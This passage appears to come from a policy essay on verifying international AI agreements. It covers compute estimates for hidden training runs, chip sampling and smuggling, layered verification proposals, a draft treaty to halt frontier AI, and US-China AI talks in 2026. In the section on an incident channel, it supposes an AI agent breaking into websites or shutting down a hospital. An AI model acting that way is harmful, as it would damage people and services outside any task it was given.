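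Inspectors' target time would depend on how long a hidden training run takes, which can be roughly estimated. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need 289 days, so a yearly inspection could easily miss the whole run. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 29 days, which is about the IAEA's target time for detecting diverted plutonium. Newer chips would shorten both times.

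The IAEA's record also shows the limits of a system that starts with declarations. Iraq accepted its inspections while secretly pursuing a bomb at sites it hadn't declared, and the agency learned how far the programme had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. States then agreed to a protocol that lets inspectors ask for much wider access, though each state decides whether to sign it. The inspectors did better in North Korea, where they noticed in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. The agency reported this to the Security Council, but it depended on other governments to stop the programme. They failed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

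### Checking chips and training runs

Training a model takes a lot of hardware, which inspectors can count even though they can't physically measure the model itself. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a check in which each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors would confirm that the recorded training produced the snapshots, partly by repeating short stretches of it. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could gather a large secret stock.

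Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 5% of its declared chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who picked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. They could compare fingerprints of the weights, which change if anyone alters the file, without taking the weights away. But sampling more declared chips wouldn't help them find chips in a building they didn't know about.

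That gap is serious because people already move chips in secret. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. In practice many buyers hold them, which makes such a run much harder to organise. Countries enforcing a treaty would still have to find most of those chips or allow for them.

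Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would use six largely independent layers of verification, so that a state couldn't cheat by defeating only one:

- security features built into the chips themselves;
- two kinds of separate monitoring device attached to the chips, which could for example record network traffic or measure physical signals such as power use;
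- three methods that rely on people, including protection for whistleblowers.

The attached devices may matter more than they seem to, because they could work with chips that the inspecting country didn't design. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they can still buy and are trying to build their own. A safeguard built into Nvidia's chips would then fail to cover a growing share of China's computing power, and China would have little reason to trust it anyway.

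Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or seriously stress-tested many of these technologies. They also warn that a system able to monitor the world's AI computing could help somebody abuse or concentrate power, so it would need strong limits. Their proposal covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which agreements states could verify even if they trusted each other very little. It finds that many look verifiable without speculative technology, though some would take years of preparation. Inspectors would have to learn enough to detect cheating while protecting each country's military and commercial secrets. The methods work best for AI that needs large data centres and help much less with models that run on a few machines.

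Even with perfect verification of this kind, a government would learn only how much computing a rival had used and perhaps for what. To learn whether the resulting model was dangerous, it would still need evaluators with access to the model. Frontier companies already find that access hard to allow, even when the evaluators come from a friendly non-profit in the same country. AAL-4, the audit level that Brundage and colleagues designed for such agreements, is still a proposal.

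### Proposals for a halt

Some campaigners want states to use these tools to stop frontier development rather than inspect it. Yudkowsky and Soares' institute has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American legal threshold, and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent.

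The limit is as low as 16 chips because 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a month, whereas 16 would need about five years. A cluster of 1,000 chips uses roughly one or two megawatts of power, little enough to hide in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors would therefore have to find many small sites, whereas under a limit of 10²⁶ operations they could concentrate on huge data centres that satellites can see. The draft would also restrict some research, since better methods would otherwise make the limit useless, but inspectors would find secret research much harder to detect than hidden chips.

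In November 2026, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A national halt would be quicker to enact than a treaty, but unless other countries followed, it would leave America exposed to the payoff of 0 in the first table. A country that expected disaster from its own AI might still prefer to halt alone.

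### What the United States and China have agreed

During Trump's state visit in May, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold formal talks on AI, and Beijing confirmed the agreement afterwards (SCMP, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Their negotiators discussed AI again just before the September summit and described the wider trade consultations as candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

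After that summit, the White House announced a U.S.-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two countries to alert each other to incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the next meeting was due by November, but that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain.

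In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, described what the channel would need. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other and employ technical staff to handle the alerts. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. The United States does not fully meet the first requirement, because only state laws require developers to report AI incidents. California gives them 15 days, so if an agent shut down a Chinese hospital, the alert could arrive too late to ease tensions.

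On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a small step towards a shared check. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

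Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to cooperate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super". This was a notable change from his speech at the UN. However, WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails, their timing or how they would apply.

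Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that a human should always take part in decisions on major military action. No written statement from the meeting includes this, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The presidents discussed AI in November, but neither side has publicly described a working session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. The two governments may have held a session privately. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented through data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes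 linger*.

### The international bodies

Several governments formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU, but not China. It took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members have tested models together and compared methods, including for AI agents, which should make their scores more consistent. But each member depends on its own agreements with developers, and the network can't give Kenya's experts access to a model that OpenAI has shown only to Britain's.

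The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and limited its work to non-military uses. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Bengio chairs the separate International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts contributed to and whose second full edition came out in February 2026. Both can give governments a common account of the science, but neither can demand unpublished records from a company, so they would have trouble assessing a model that its developer used only internally.

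The table shows how fully each arrangement provides the three powers an outside check needs. Of these arrangements, only the Security Council can legally force a state to act, and the United States and China can each veto any attempt.

| | See | Report | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | What each government chooses to share | To the other government | No |
| Network of government institutes | Only through its members' own agreements | Yes, within those agreements | No |
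| UN scientific panel | Published evidence and voluntary contributions | Yes | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published evidence | Yes | No |
| UN Security Council | No AI inspectors | Yes, through public meetings | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes it |

The full version of the Institute for Progress plan would start with existing bodies. The United States would use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI abilities, while the national institutes built the technical skills to check compliance. Even if no treaty followed, a tool that let China confirm the size of an American training run without seeing the model would let an auditor in Illinois do the same.
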